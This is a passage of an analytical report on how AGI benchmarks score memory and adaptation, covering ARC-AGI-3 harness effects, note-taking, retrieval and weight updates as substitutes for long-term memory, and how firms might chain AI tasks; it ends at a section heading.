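Hendrycks and colleagues test long-term memory storage by giving the AI some information, letting it have other experiences, and then asking about the information in a new session. Most items put 48 hours' worth of experience in between, and a few put a week's worth. In one item, the tester teaches the AI an arbitrary, named cipher and later asks for a message in it. In another, a user asks the AI to always use the Oxford comma (the comma before "and" in a list), and after a week's worth of experience the tester checks whether it still does so without a reminder. The tester must disable external tools for all these items.

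Hendrycks and colleagues require a new session so that the test measures storage and not working memory. Without this rule, a model could pass by looking back at the original cipher. This is realistic because a context window of a million tokens could just about hold two days of non-stop reading at 250 words a minute, which comes to 720,000 words.

GPT-5 would fail because it is tested in a new session. Its weights haven't changed and its context window is empty, so it retains nothing about the cipher and would fail after five minutes as surely as after a week. The length of the delay matters only for a system that keeps something between sessions.

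Many products do save things, such as memories or files. The rule gives internet search as its example of an external tool and doesn't mention saved notes. But Hendrycks and colleagues treat searching private documents as a workaround, so they would presumably exclude notes too. If notes were allowed, a product could write down the cipher and the comma rule and read both back a week later. Six of the ten points for memory storage are for things that fit easily into text, including stories, procedures, telephone numbers and word lists. The other four mostly involve faces, voices, films and diagrams. A product with good text notes might therefore score up to six out of ten, which would raise GPT-5's total from 57% to 63%. This is an upper estimate because it assumes the product saves the right things and finds them again.

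### Which workarounds the rules allow

The rules forbid notes but allow written reasoning. GPT-5 took the tests in "Auto" mode, in which it can write out intermediate steps before answering a hard question. This seems to fit Hendrycks and colleagues' own description of a workaround, because the model uses a strength in reading and writing to make up for a weakness in logic. If testers banned written reasoning as they ban notes, GPT-5 would probably lose some of its seven points for reasoning.

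It is hard to find a principle that separates reasoning from notes. Reasoning takes place within the session and notes outlast it, but the model writes both down and then reads them. The amount of computation doesn't separate them either. Hendrycks and colleagues criticise long contexts for using a lot of computation, but long reasoning does too.

The best defence of the rules is that they copy those of tests for people. Someone taking a memory test may think before she answers, but she may not look at her notes. This fits the aim of checking whether an AI has the abilities that people have. But Hendrycks and colleagues make an exception for current affairs, where they let the AI search the web to answer questions such as who is president of the United States. A model with fixed weights can't know the result of an election held after its training, so search compensates for the same inability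 to take in new information that the memory test penalises.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* argues that definitions of AGI contain hidden choices of this kind, including the "conditions of access and effort", and that these choices largely determine the verdict. The zero for memory storage is correct for GPT-5 without its notes. Whether it also describes the product a firm buys depends on what information the product saves.

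### Pass marks

Raven's Progressive Matrices show how a pass mark can produce a zero. Each puzzle is a pattern with a missing piece, and the test-taker has to work out the rule to find it. A result below the human median earns nothing, so a model at the 49th percentile gets the same zero as one that guesses. Half of all people would also get a zero, including many who do skilled work.

Visual reasoning has a stricter rule. A model earns both points if it reaches the 80% pass mark on each of five benchmarks, and otherwise earns none. The benchmarks cover skills such as mentally folding shapes, reading charts and telling the time from a clock face. GPT-5 scored 27 percentage points higher than GPT-4o on part of one benchmark, but stayed below the pass mark and got zero for visual reasoning. Similarly, a model that cut its false answers on SimpleQA from 30% to 6% would be much safer to rely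 on for facts, but would still get zero out of four for avoiding hallucination.

The zero for adaptation comes from the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which the test-taker sorts cards by an unstated rule that changes without warning. A test-taker who makes fewer than 15 errors earns the point. GPT-5's score doesn't show whether it made 16 errors or 60, yet this zero alone made its reasoning score collapse under Fourati's geometric mean. A rule that penalizes zeros heavily needs scores where zero means no ability, and pass/fail scores don't meet that requirement.

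GPT-5 scores zero for memory storage because it has nothing to recall in a new session, not because it narrowly misses a pass mark. But pass marks could hide the progress of its successors. One item requires the AI to recall a set of 10 to 20 words with at least 90% accuracy. A system that reliably remembered eight words out of ten would fail, although it would be much better than one that remembered none.

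### Pictures and text

A model can also score low because it can't perceive the question. For example, models' scores on the text and picture versions of the Raven's puzzles differ by 15 to 40 points. Top models did better than most people on the text version and worse than most on the picture version. Each version is worth two marks, so GPT-5's two out of four would be consistent with full marks for the text and none for the pictures.

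Khoja and Hiscott attribute the gap to perception. They also cite an engineer who enlarged puzzles from ARC-AGI, a series of abstract reasoning tests, without changing their logic. The models did much worse on the larger versions, while a person would hardly notice the difference.

Both results have another possible explanation. Describing a Raven's puzzle in words requires deciding which features to mention, such as the number of dots or the direction of a line, and picking out those features is part of solving the puzzle. The text version may therefore be easier to solve as well as easier to read. The enlarged puzzles gave the models a longer input, so the drop may partly reflect trouble with long inputs. Even so, the gap on the Raven's puzzles makes it hard to treat the picture score as a measure of reasoning alone.

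The cause of a failure matters to anyone who wants to use the system. If an insurer's assistant misjudges claims because it misreads photographs of forms, better reasoning won't help much, but typed forms might. If it can't follow the logic of the policy, typed forms will change very little.

### The low scores on ARC-AGI-3

Scores on ARC-AGI-3, the latest test in that series, were also near zero in spring 2026 and then rose very quickly. The test consists of 135 unfamiliar games without instructions, and an agent has to carry what it learns from one level to the next.

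The score measures efficiency as well as success. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, had about 500 members of the public play the games. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by the players who finished it. An agent gets less credit if it needs more actions than the baseline, so it can make progress and still score low. Claude Opus 4.7, an Anthropic model, finished the first level of one game in 37 actions and scored 2.04% for the game. People have solved every game, but OpenAI estimates from the records of play that the average human tester would score only 48%.

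When ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, every leading model scored below 1%. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that the test's creators took this to show how far AI remained from human adaptability. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7, and examines 160 of their attempts to see what went wrong.

The models' most common failure was noticing what an action did without working out how it helped. In one game, Opus 4.7 learned within six moves that one control turned a container and another dipped it in paint, but it never combined them to copy the target picture. The models also mistook new games for familiar ones. GPT-5.5, for example, treated a game about key combinations as the arcade game Breakout. Sometimes the models finished a level by luck and took a wrong theory into the next. Opus 4.7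 finished the first level of one game in 37 actions while misunderstanding what clicking did, and it never got past the second level, where this mattered.

### Changing the harness

In July, OpenAI found another cause. Its newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored 7.8%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action. Sol still had its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves.

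OpenAI changed two settings. One kept the reasoning from turn to turn, and the other, called compaction, summarised old material instead of deleting it. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and its output was about one-sixth as long.

This may explain some of what ARC Prize saw in GPT-5.5, which named the right idea in one game but kept going back to other theories. A person who forgot her reasoning after every move might play much the same way. It is less clear that this explains Opus 4.7's score of 0.18%. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* describes a dispute over whether ARC Prize tested OpenAI's models through an older interface that lacked features already available for Claude. If it did, Opus 4.7 got its score without that handicap.

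ARC Prize now publishes two scores. Its standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter instead uses the developer's own tools for keeping reasoning and summarising long sessions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that GPT-6 Astra's 62.7% and 99.9% come from these two set-ups. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives the latest scores, which ARC Prize released on 4 December.

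| Model | Date of score (2026) | Standard harness | With added software |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Spring | 0.43% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Spring | 0.18% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (public games) | July | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July and August | 30% | 100% (NVIDIA's agent system) |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December | 49.8% | 97.5% |
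| Claude Fable 5.2 | December | 81.2% | – |

NVIDIA (2026) obtained the result for Claude Opus 5 by running the model inside its own agent system, and concluded that such results can come from system design as well as the model's ability. Constantin (2026) takes a stronger view of the September scores in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*.

Good results needed a stronger model as well as a harness that preserved the model's work. Sol also had retained reasoning and compaction, but it reached only 38.3%. Astra scored 99.9% on a separate set of games, which had been harder for Sol than the public ones. Even with the standard harness, Astra's 62.7% was far above any spring model's score.

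The adapter also made Astra's runs cheaper. Astra's best run cost about $19,000 with the adapter and $26,000 without it. On games that it solved both ways, Astra used 49% fewer tokens with the adapter. Forgetting wasted computation here, which counters the objection by Hendrycks and colleagues that workarounds for memory are inefficient. However, these games are much shorter than a month of office work, so the saving may not carry over.

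With the standard harness, Astra's score also varied with how much reasoning the testers allowed, from 17.5% at the low setting to 62.7% at the maximum. With the adapter, it stayed between 96.7% and 99.9% at every setting. A single figure for Astra's ability to learn a new game would therefore be misleading without the test conditions.

### Low scores and useful work

In spring, ARC Prize predicted that agents doing real work would meet unfamiliar websites, forms and internal tools, and would often fail there just as the models had failed in the games. On that view, a model scoring under 10% should perform poorly in any unfamiliar work setting.

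GPT-5.6 Sol did a great deal of useful work despite its low score of 7.8%. According to OpenAI, it solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing open problem in mathematics. OpenAI also reports that Sol rewrote and optimised the core code that runs the company's models, which helped make them cheaper to serve.

These examples don't refute ARC Prize's prediction, which was about unfamiliar surroundings. OpenAI had trained Sol to write this kind of code, and a mathematician can state a conjecture completely at the start. A closer comparison is Slay the Spire 2, a game released after Sol's training data ended. Sol beat a randomised daily challenge in the game while running in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, which keeps the model's reasoning. But the game is a sequel, so Sol may have known a lot about how to play it. A proper test would give several agents the same unfamiliar office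 software and check whether those with low ARC-AGI-3 scores failed more often.

The near-zero scores were also a poor guide to how long the weakness would last, because scores rose from below 1% in March to 99.9% in September. A nearly perfect score doesn't mean that AI has mastered learning in general, either. ARC Prize points out that its games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world, and it doesn't claim that Astra is an AGI.

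### Why strict tests are still useful

Strict tests show what fails when an aid is missing, as sometimes happens in practice. For example, OpenAI advises developers to stop using its older interface and to turn on retained reasoning and compaction, which means a firm can build a product without these aids. That firm's customers would get a system more like the one that scored 7.8%, and a test that always included the aids would not reveal this.

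Saved notes can fail in similar ways. A bookkeeping assistant may do well for months because it reads a file of the firm's rules each morning. If someone moves the file, or a new client forbids stored data, the assistant will again have no information about the firm. A zero for memory storage correctly predicts this failure, which a high score for the complete product could hide.

Strict rules also make comparisons fairer. ARC Prize argues that its standard harness contains all the information needed to solve each game, treats every company's model alike, and sets conditions that a future AGI should be able to handle. With special software, a high score might come from what the programmers knew about the test. The Decoder reported that François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, responded to OpenAI's results by saying that harnesses built for the benchmark are off limits, but that general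 settings open to every customer are acceptable if testers report them along with the cost.

But a test can impose limits on a model that no human test imposes on people. The people who played ARC-AGI-3 had no scratch pad and couldn't run code, so it is reasonable to score a model separately when it has these tools. Those players could, however, remember what they had been thinking one move earlier, and Sol could not in the original harness. The ban on notes in the memory test is easier to defend, because people taking such tests don't have notes either.

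For an employer, the strict score is most useful alongside a score for the system as the firm will actually run it. If an assistant scores zero on the cipher item without its notes, the firm learns only how it performs when the notes are missing. If the assistant passes with them, the firm also learns that the work depends on the notes and can decide how carefully to protect them.

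## Whether notes, long contexts and retrieval can replace long-term memory

Suppose a firm's accountants agree on a new balance-sheet format on Tuesday. On Friday, one of them opens a new session and asks an AI assistant for a balance sheet "to match the new standard discussed this week". The assistant can get the format right only if its software puts the decision back into the context window or someone has trained the new format into the model's weights.

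### From Tuesday to Friday

The simplest method is never to end the session. The software keeps every message since Tuesday and sends them all to the model with each new request. This preserves everything until the context window is full, but the model has to reprocess the record each time, and the decision about the format is somewhere among thousands of unrelated lines.

When the context window fills up, the software can use compaction and continue from a summary of the record. Rereading the summary takes little compute, but the model has to choose what to keep before anyone knows what Friday's question will be. "The firm adopted a new balance-sheet format" may accurately summarize Tuesday's meeting, but it doesn't explain how to format a balance sheet. The losses also build up, because each summary condenses the previous one. OpenAI acknowledges in *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of its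 September 2026 model, that each compaction can leave out why a fix failed or how a component behaves. Claude Code undid Patel's improvement because of a gap like this.

The assistant can also write the format into a file on Tuesday and read the file on Friday. If the software loads the file at the start of every session, the model always has it, but the file takes up space each time, so this suits a short list of rules better than a year of correspondence. With a larger collection of notes, the assistant has to realise on Friday that a relevant note exists. To help with this, *Remember When It Matters* (2026) adds a second model that follows an agent's work and inserts reminders. The reminders helped most when they brought back a specific finding or rule that the agent was about to ignore, such as an airline's policy that it had read many turns earlier. General summaries mattered much less.

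Search avoids some of these problems by keeping all the original messages. A program turns each stored passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, does the same with Friday's request, and returns the passages whose numbers are closest. Each search takes little compute, but the model receives only passages that resemble the request. If somebody said on Tuesday, "Let's use the auditors' layout from now on," the search might miss it, because the sentence doesn't mention a standard or a balance sheet.

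Finally, a developer can train the model further on Tuesday's discussion, so that the format becomes part of the weights and needs no space in the window. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) describes all of these methods with one formula:

(θₙ₊₁, sₙ₊₁) = U(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ)

Here θ stands for the weights, s for everything the system saves outside them, and e for new experience. The rule U updates the weights and saved material. Saving messages, summaries or notes changes s but not θ, while further training changes θ. By this definition, an assistant that does better work because its notes file is better has learned. Hendrycks and colleagues would call the same improvement a workaround.

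### How much work fits in a context window

An office worker who reads 30,000 tokens of text a day would read 15 million tokens in 500 working days, or about two years. That is a modest daily amount, roughly 22,500 words, which take 90 minutes to read at 250 words a minute.

Context windows on sale in late 2026 are much smaller than that. OpenAI's developer page *GPT-6 Astra* lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens, of which at most 922,000 can be input. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* page lists one million. The software directory TrustList gives the same figure in *Gemini 4 Neon* (2026), its page for a Google model released in November. At 30,000 tokens a day, about 30 working days would fit within Astra's input limit. Two years would fill more than 16 such windows. The six months that Patel gives a new video editor would fill about four if the job were all text, but a single hour of video would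 fill one.

The price of rereading a long history depends heavily on the supplier. OpenAI charges $10 per million input tokens for Astra and doubles the rate for prompts above 272,000 tokens, so a request with 900,000 tokens of history costs $18 for input alone. If the start of the prompt is the same as last time, OpenAI can reuse its earlier processing and charge a tenth as much, or $1.80. Even at that rate, 50 such requests a day would cost $90. With Gemini 4 Neon, the same history costs $2.70 the first time and about 14 cents when reused, so the daily cost would be below $10. A search that returns 5,000 relevant tokens adds only five cents to a request at OpenAI's standard rate. Hendrycks and colleagues are therefore right that long contexts are an inefficient way to remember things, although some suppliers' prices are low enough that a firm might not mind.

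The working record for a window of 15 million tokens would also take up 4.8 terabytes of computer memory, at the 320 kilobytes per token that Patel gives for Llama 3 70B. That is about a third of the fast memory in one of Nvidia's 72-chip GB200 racks, and it would serve a single user.

Even when the history fits in the context window, the model may not find what it needs. OpenAI tests this by placing eight nearly identical requests in a very long conversation and asking the model to reproduce its answer to one of them. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 91.5% on conversations of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens and 73.8% on conversations of 512,000 to a million. Astra scored 100% and 96.3%, so most of the loss at length disappeared within one model generation. But the test only requires the model to find and repeat a passage. Drawing conclusions from many small events, as a new employee does in her first months,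 is a different and probably harder use of the same record.

### Recalling what somebody said

In *Memory Tax*, He, Zhoubian and colleagues (2026) asked the same models questions about long histories and varied only what the models were given from those histories. They compared no history, the whole history, a plain search of the original records, and 11 memory systems, which process the history before any question arrives, for example by summarising it or by extracting and linking facts.

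The researchers used three tests. LongMemEval consists largely of questions that a model can answer by finding the right passage. PersonaMem-v2 has questions about preferences that users revealed indirectly. MINT-Eval requires the model to keep track of several things that are easy to confuse. The table gives the percentage of answers from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna that another model judged correct.

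| What Luna could see | LongMemEval | PersonaMem-v2 | MINT-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No history | 17.6 | 28.5 | 8.5 |
| The whole history | 84.0 | 43.6 | 39.7 |
| Results of a plain search, two rounds | 90.0 | 48.4 | 34.5 |
| The best of the 11 memory systems | 84.0 | 45.9 | 38.4 |
| The worst of the 11 memory systems | 63.0 | 38.2 | 22.9 |
| Only the relevant passages | 92.8 | 69.7 | – |

For simple recall, plain search almost fully replaces memory. Two rounds of search raised Luna's accuracy from 17.6% to 90.0%, less than three points below its score when given exactly the right passages. One round gave 82.0%. Luna did worse reading the whole history than searching it twice, even though the whole history contains every answer. This gap was larger for Qwen3.6-27B, a smaller open model, which scored 84.6% with only the relevant passages, 81.4% with search and 68.4% with the whole history.

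Unstated preferences were much harder. Luna scored 48.4% on PersonaMem-v2 with search, and would have scored 69.7% with perfect search. It got the remaining 30% of questions wrong even with the evidence in front of it, so better search would not have helped. On this kind of work, an employer who fully solved the memory problem would still be limited by the model's ability to infer what people want from how they behave.

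On MINT-Eval, Luna did best when given the whole history, probably because a search can return one relevant event and miss the others. But its best result was below 40%. He and colleagues tested Luna at a low reasoning setting, so a stronger model might do considerably better. They also used samples of 10% to 20% of the questions, so gaps of a few points between methods may be due to chance.

Across three models and three tests, all 99 results from the 11 specialised memory systems were better than having no history, but only nine were better than two rounds of plain search, which usually cost much less. One reason is that the systems discard information before anyone asks for it. When the researchers traced a sample of facts, PlugMem had kept 79.6% of them intact and Memory-R2 had kept 72.6%. MemoryOS had kept 98.4%, but Luna still scored ten points lower with it on LongMemEval than with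 plain search. Processing can also make a fact harder to find by splitting it across several entries, mixing it with unrelated material or rewording it.

Keeping the original records alongside the processed ones helped. With Qwen3.6-27B, it raised the LongMemEval score of one system, SimpleMem, from 73.6% to 82.8%, slightly above the score for plain search. OpenAI uses a similar design in Codex, where Astra keeps notes from one context window to the next and can search the earlier windows for anything the notes omit. OpenAI's announcement doesn't measure how much this helps.

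Firms also change models, sometimes several times a year. In a study by He and colleagues, one model built the memory and another answered from it. With many of the memory systems, accuracy varied more between models than it did with plain search. A firm that keeps its original messages therefore has some protection when it changes models.

### Getting better with practice

Remembering a detail, such as the format used on Tuesday, is different from improving with practice, such as making fewer mistakes in the hundredth balance sheet than in the first. *Reliable Knowledge Acquisition for Continual Learning Agents* (2026) describes these as two lines of research. The first grew out of personal assistants and involves storing past events, personal details and preferences. In the second, researchers try to extract know-how from finished tasks, such as a procedure that worked or a lesson from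 a failure.

Know-how is harder to measure, because an agent's results can improve for reasons other than memory, such as later tasks being easier. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) recommends running the same tasks twice, once with the agent's accumulated experience and once after a reset, and comparing the results.

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison in six fields, including sales forecasting, software engineering and poker. In one task, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of product reviews. It can make up to 15 exploratory queries per question, and scores higher if it makes fewer. The database has odd conventions, such as storing prices in cents for electronics and in dollars for other products. An agent that learns these early can answer later questions with fewer queries. Halfway through,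 the researchers rename the tables, so some of what the agent has learned becomes wrong.

Asawa and colleagues measured how much of the available room for improvement each system used:

gain = (score with experience − score without) ÷ (maximum score − score without)

A system that scores 40 out of 100 when it starts each task afresh and 55 when it keeps its experience gains 15 of a possible 60 points, or 25%. The table shows the average gain over the six fields for two models with different kinds of memory.

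| Model | Memory method | Gain | Cost of a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Whole history in the window | 25.4% | $30.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Code, with compaction | 23.9% | $38.60 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Notepad that the model rewrites | 18.2% | $31.50 |
| GPT-5.4 | Mem0, which extracts and retrieves memories | 20.2% | $18.30 |
| GPT-5.4 | Whole history in the window | 20.1% | $18.40 |
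| GPT-5.4 | Codex, with compaction | 14.6% | $27.20 |
| GPT-5.4 | ACE, which maintains a playbook of lessons | 8.6% | $62.80 |
| GPT-5.4 | Notepad that the model rewrites | 7.8% | $14.30 |

Every method produced some learning with the weights fixed, which is evidence against the claim that a frozen model cannot improve on the job at all. But no system achieved much more than 25% of the possible improvement. That percentage is measured against the maximum possible score, which a person might not reach either, so it doesn't show how the systems compare with a person who had the same practice. Several of the differences in the table are within the margin of error, including those between the two best methods for each model.

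Keeping the raw history did at least as well as nearly every more elaborate method. ACE cost more than three times as much and achieved less than half the gain. Asawa and colleagues found that saved lessons often did harm because agents generalised too quickly from a few cases or kept relying on outdated beliefs. For example, an agent might record that all prices are in cents when only electronics prices are. Checking a lesson before saving it would help, but *Reliable Knowledge Acquisition for Continual Learning Agents* points out that existing methods do this by repeating old tasks or running extra ones, which is expensive and often impossible once the environment has changed.

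The best system, Sonnet 4.6 with its whole history, improved most clearly at sales forecasting and at monitoring radio signals, where it had to remember which transmitters existed even when they were silent. It improved very little at poker, at forecasting disease outbreaks or in an unfamiliar codebase. The radio task depended on remembering facts, and a list of transmitters fits easily into notes, whereas a poker opponent's style of play is harder to put into words. This doesn't explain the codebase result, because a codebase's layout can also go into notes. Perhaps experience adds little to that task because the agent can always reread the code, which is Amodei's argument about programming.

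The *Continual Learning Exam* is closer to office work. Its 120 tasks come from 89 professional roles, and each has five assignments that build on one another. An agent must pass one before attempting the next. The best system, Claude Code with Claude Opus 5, passed 47.7% of the assignments and finished all five in 23.3% of the tasks. The model's weights stayed fixed, and the agent carried its saved material forward. A second attempt after feedback raised completion by a median of 5.3 percentage points across 17 set-ups.

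The total looks low partly because of the rules. An agent with a steady 75% chance of passing each assignment it reached would finish about 24% of the tasks and pass about 46% of the assignments, close to the actual figures. The exam mainly compares one attempt with two, so it doesn't isolate the effect of saved experience as Asawa and colleagues' reset does. But the exam suggests how much autonomy current systems have in learning. In products such as Codex and Claude Cowork, fixed rules still govern how an agent saves and reuses its experience, although the agent is starting to make some of the choices about what to keep.

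Practice can also make an agent more dependable. *DAEDALUS* (2026) describes an agent that sets itself practice tasks and saves general rules from them. Afterwards, the share of tasks it completed in all five of five attempts was 1.7 to 2.2 times as high. Rules saved by one family of models also helped agents from another. Three rival methods, including ACE, sometimes left the agent worse off than with no memory, which fits ACE's weak results in the previous experiment. Results were also mixed in a study by He and colleagues, where saved strategies could beat a plain search of old attempts on web tasks, but several kinds of saved experience did worse than plain search on tasks that involved software tools.

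How much notes help depends on the model that uses them. Anthropic had two of its models play Slay the Spire, a card game that takes many decisions to finish, with and without persistent files. The files improved Claude Fable 5's performance three times as much as they improved the older Claude Opus 4.8's. Anthropic gives only this ratio, so both gains could be large or small. Still, it suggests that notes can become more useful as models get better at deciding what to write down and when to read it, even if the file system stays the same.

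### Changing the weights

Training the lesson into the model is the method closest to human memory. Patel favours it, as do Hendrycks and colleagues. Its best-known drawback is catastrophic forgetting. Researchers showed in 1989 that when a neural network learns a second task, it can overwrite what it learned for the first, because both tasks share the same weights. An assistant trained on the new balance-sheet format could become worse at something nobody thought to check.

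Developers can partly remedy this by mixing old examples in with the new ones, or by training only an adapter, the kind of add-on that Hendrycks and colleagues might accept as memory. A firm would still have to pay for training and maintain its own adapter. It would also lose the main convenience of a notes file, which is that anyone can open it and correct a line.

In November 2026, a team led by Jiajun Fan published a more direct approach, in which a model edits its own weights. Faisal (2026), in *An AI Model Just Rewrote Its Own Weights*, reports that the researchers gave an open 27-billion-weight model access to its weights and its graded answers to mathematics problems. The model compared its finished answers with those that ran out of space, found a pattern in its internal activity that separated them, and weakened that pattern. Its accuracy on 490 new problems rose by 6.6 percentage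 points. Downes (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, thinks people may come to see the paper as a major turning point, and notes that the repairs worked better in larger models.

This is real progress on learning from mistakes, but the model found and reduced a general fault in how it answered rather than storing an event. The accountant needs the model to learn a particular decision from a particular meeting without damaging anything else. Asawa and colleagues did not test any method that changes weights, so we can't tell from their results whether a model trained on its own experience would beat the same model with good notes.

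### Notebooks and pagers

Hendrycks and colleagues' word "amnesia" suggests a comparison with people who have lost the ability to form new memories, many of whom use notes. *Memory rehabilitation*, a review of treatments, describes a 19-year-old with severe memory problems who learned to keep a notebook of appointments, names, transport and daily events. Over six months of intensive training, the patient learned what each part of the notebook was for, then how to record things in it, and then how to use it in daily life. A language model, by contrast, can start using a notes file after one sentence of instruction.

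A pager needs less effort from the patient, since it goes off by itself at the right time. *Technologies to Support Community-Dwelling Persons With Dementia* reports that a randomised trial of one such service, NeuroPage, found that it significantly reduced failures of memory and planning. Most participants had brain injuries, and few had dementia. Like the second model in *Remember When It Matters*, the pager delivers a reminder without anyone having to remember to look for it.

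Neither device repairs memory. A pager can remind someone to take her tablets at eight, but only if someone else has foreseen the need and entered the reminder, so it can't help her recall what her daughter said at breakfast. Another prompting device had no effect on patients' quality of life, though technical faults may explain that. In one study of tracking devices, only a minority of patients used them successfully, and a passing vehicle injured one patient.

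The comparison with amnesia is also misleading about skills. Many people with amnesia get better at a physical skill by practising it, even if they don't remember the practice. A model with fixed weights doesn't improve this way, and without its notes it is exactly as good as it was at release. Calling this amnesia therefore understates how well models use notes and overstates how well they pick up skills.

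### Which jobs can run on notes

The balance sheet is an easy case because the decision was explicit, it fits into a few hundred tokens, and the firm knows it will matter again. Someone can put it in a file that loads at the start of every session, for less than a cent each time. The model then has nothing to search for and very little to overlook. The fourth premise of the weakest-link inference, that nothing else can supply the missing ability, is false here.

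It is probably also false for the client who rejected a proposal in March, because the rejection is in writing and a search for the client's name in June should find it. But Luna's 90% on direct recall means one answer in ten was wrong. A firm can accept that error rate when a person will read the draft proposal before it goes out, but not when the assistant sends the proposal without review.

Notes are a poor substitute when nobody has stated what the assistant needs to know. An account manager, for example, learns what a client will tolerate from many small signs over a year. On tests of this kind, Luna was wrong more than half the time with every type of memory. It had trouble both finding the signs and interpreting them, so better memory alone would not have been enough. Jobs that depend on a gradually improving skill fall in between. Saved experience clearly helps with them, but the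 systems that Asawa and colleagues tested achieved only about a quarter of the possible improvement.

There is very little evidence either way for Patel's video editor. The questions in He et al. are in English and concern fixed histories, whereas an editor works with footage and with a client whose tastes change. Asawa et al. use sequences of tens of problems, and note that longer ones would be slower, more expensive and harder to validate. None of these experiments follows one system through months of a real job alongside a human newcomer, so they can't show whether an assistant with good notes would keep improving after the first few weeks, as Patel's editors did, or level off.

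## Whether work can be redesigned around a missing ability

An employer can give an AI system notes to help it do a job as it stands, or change the job so that it no longer requires the ability the system lacks. The accountants who agreed on a new balance-sheet format could build it into a template for every new sheet, so that nobody would have to remember the decision. Where such a change is possible, the third premise of the weakest-link inference is false, because the work doesn't need the ability, even if the people doing the job today use it constantly.

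### Handing over several steps at once

Demirer and colleagues model production as a fixed sequence of steps, all of which must be completed. A data scientist, for example, might define a business question, find the data, analyse them, draft a report and present it. She can do a step herself, or she can give it to an AI and check the result, trying again until the AI gets it right. She can also give the AI several consecutive steps, called a chain, and check only the final output. If she asks for a finished report, the AI may find and analyse the data without her checking either step.

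If the AI succeeds with probability q, it needs 1/q attempts on average, and she has to prompt and check each one. In a chain, every step has to succeed, so the probabilities multiply:

expected time for a chain = time to check the last step ÷ (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ)

The paper's main example has three steps:

| Step | Time by hand | Time to prompt and check one AI attempt | AI's chance of success | Expected time with AI |
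|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 25 | 95% | 26.3 |
| 2 | 6 | 3.5 | 30% | 11.7 |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 90% | 4.4 |

If each step is assigned separately, the worker should do steps 1 and 2 by hand and leave step 3 to the AI, for a total of 35.4 units of her time. If the AI does all three steps as a chain, only about 26% of attempts succeed, but checking each attempt takes her just 4 units, so the expected total is 15.6. Step 2 therefore goes to the AI, even though on its own it would take her about half as long by hand as with the AI.

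Most of the saving comes from step 1. The AI does it very reliably, but checking its work takes as long as doing the step by hand. Chaining removes that check, and a chain from step 1 to step 3 must include step 2. Without step 1, the worker would do step 2 by hand, because chaining steps 2 and 3 takes 14.8 units, compared with 10.4 for doing them separately.

The AI fails at step 2 seven times out of ten, but this only adds attempts. If it always failed, the formula would give an infinite time for any chain containing that step. A person would have to do that step, which would split the AI's work into separate runs, each with its own check. So a score of zero on a necessary step blocks a chain, but a very low score may not.

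The order of the steps also matters. In another example, AI does two steps fairly well and two badly. If the good and bad steps alternate, it isn't worth using AI at all, and the work takes 28 units. If the two good steps are next to each other, the AI can do them as a chain, and the total falls to about 24. Demirer and colleagues keep the order fixed, but a firm that can move a difficult step to the end of a process could get the same reduction without better AI.

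Improvements in the AI can also have sudden effects. In a two-step version of the main example, the worker keeps the hard step until the AI succeeds at it slightly more than 40% of the time. She then hands over both steps together, even though the AI is still much worse than she is at the hard step.

### Evidence for chains

Demirer and colleagues tested these ideas on two collections of workflows. The first covers more than 850 American occupations, with about 18,000 tasks from O*NET, the US government's database of jobs. O*NET doesn't put tasks in order, so they used GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI model, to order them. The second covers 525 business processes, such as procurement and after-sales service, whose 13,482 steps practitioners had documented in order. They used Anthropic's classification of millions of conversations with Claude to identify which tasks people were using AI for.

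AI tasks tended to occur together. The average run was 1.45 tasks long in the occupations and 1.16 in the business processes, longer than in random shuffles of the same tasks. But an average of 1.45 means more than half of the runs were a single task, so long chains were still rare.

A task was about 11 percentage points more likely to be done with AI if the task just before it was, and likewise for the task just after it. Part of this could reflect differences between occupations, since office jobs have many tasks that suit AI. When the researchers compared tasks within the same occupational group, or tasks of the same type across occupations, the effect fell to between 4 and 6 points, and tasks two places away made no detectable difference. This is fairly good evidence that immediate neighbours matter, because if some occupations were just more enthusiastic about AI, tasks two places away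 should make a difference too.

The evidence that scattered steps reduce AI use is mixed. Among business processes with the same share of steps suited to AI, an increase of one standard deviation in scatter went with a fall of 0.26 to 0.35 standard deviations in the share of steps done with AI. In the occupations, the estimates ranged from −0.01 to −0.09 and were statistically indistinguishable from zero. Demirer and colleagues think the effect is easier to detect in the business processes because the order of their steps is documented. They may be right, but they had to label each step by matching it to the most similar O*NET task, and this marked only 4% of the steps as done with AI.

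They describe all these findings as associations, not causal effects. The Claude data also don't show whether anybody checked the intermediate results, so the tests can't detect a chain directly. The findings concern work as firms currently arrange it, because firms haven't had time to redesign jobs around AI.

### Operating software without looking at the screen

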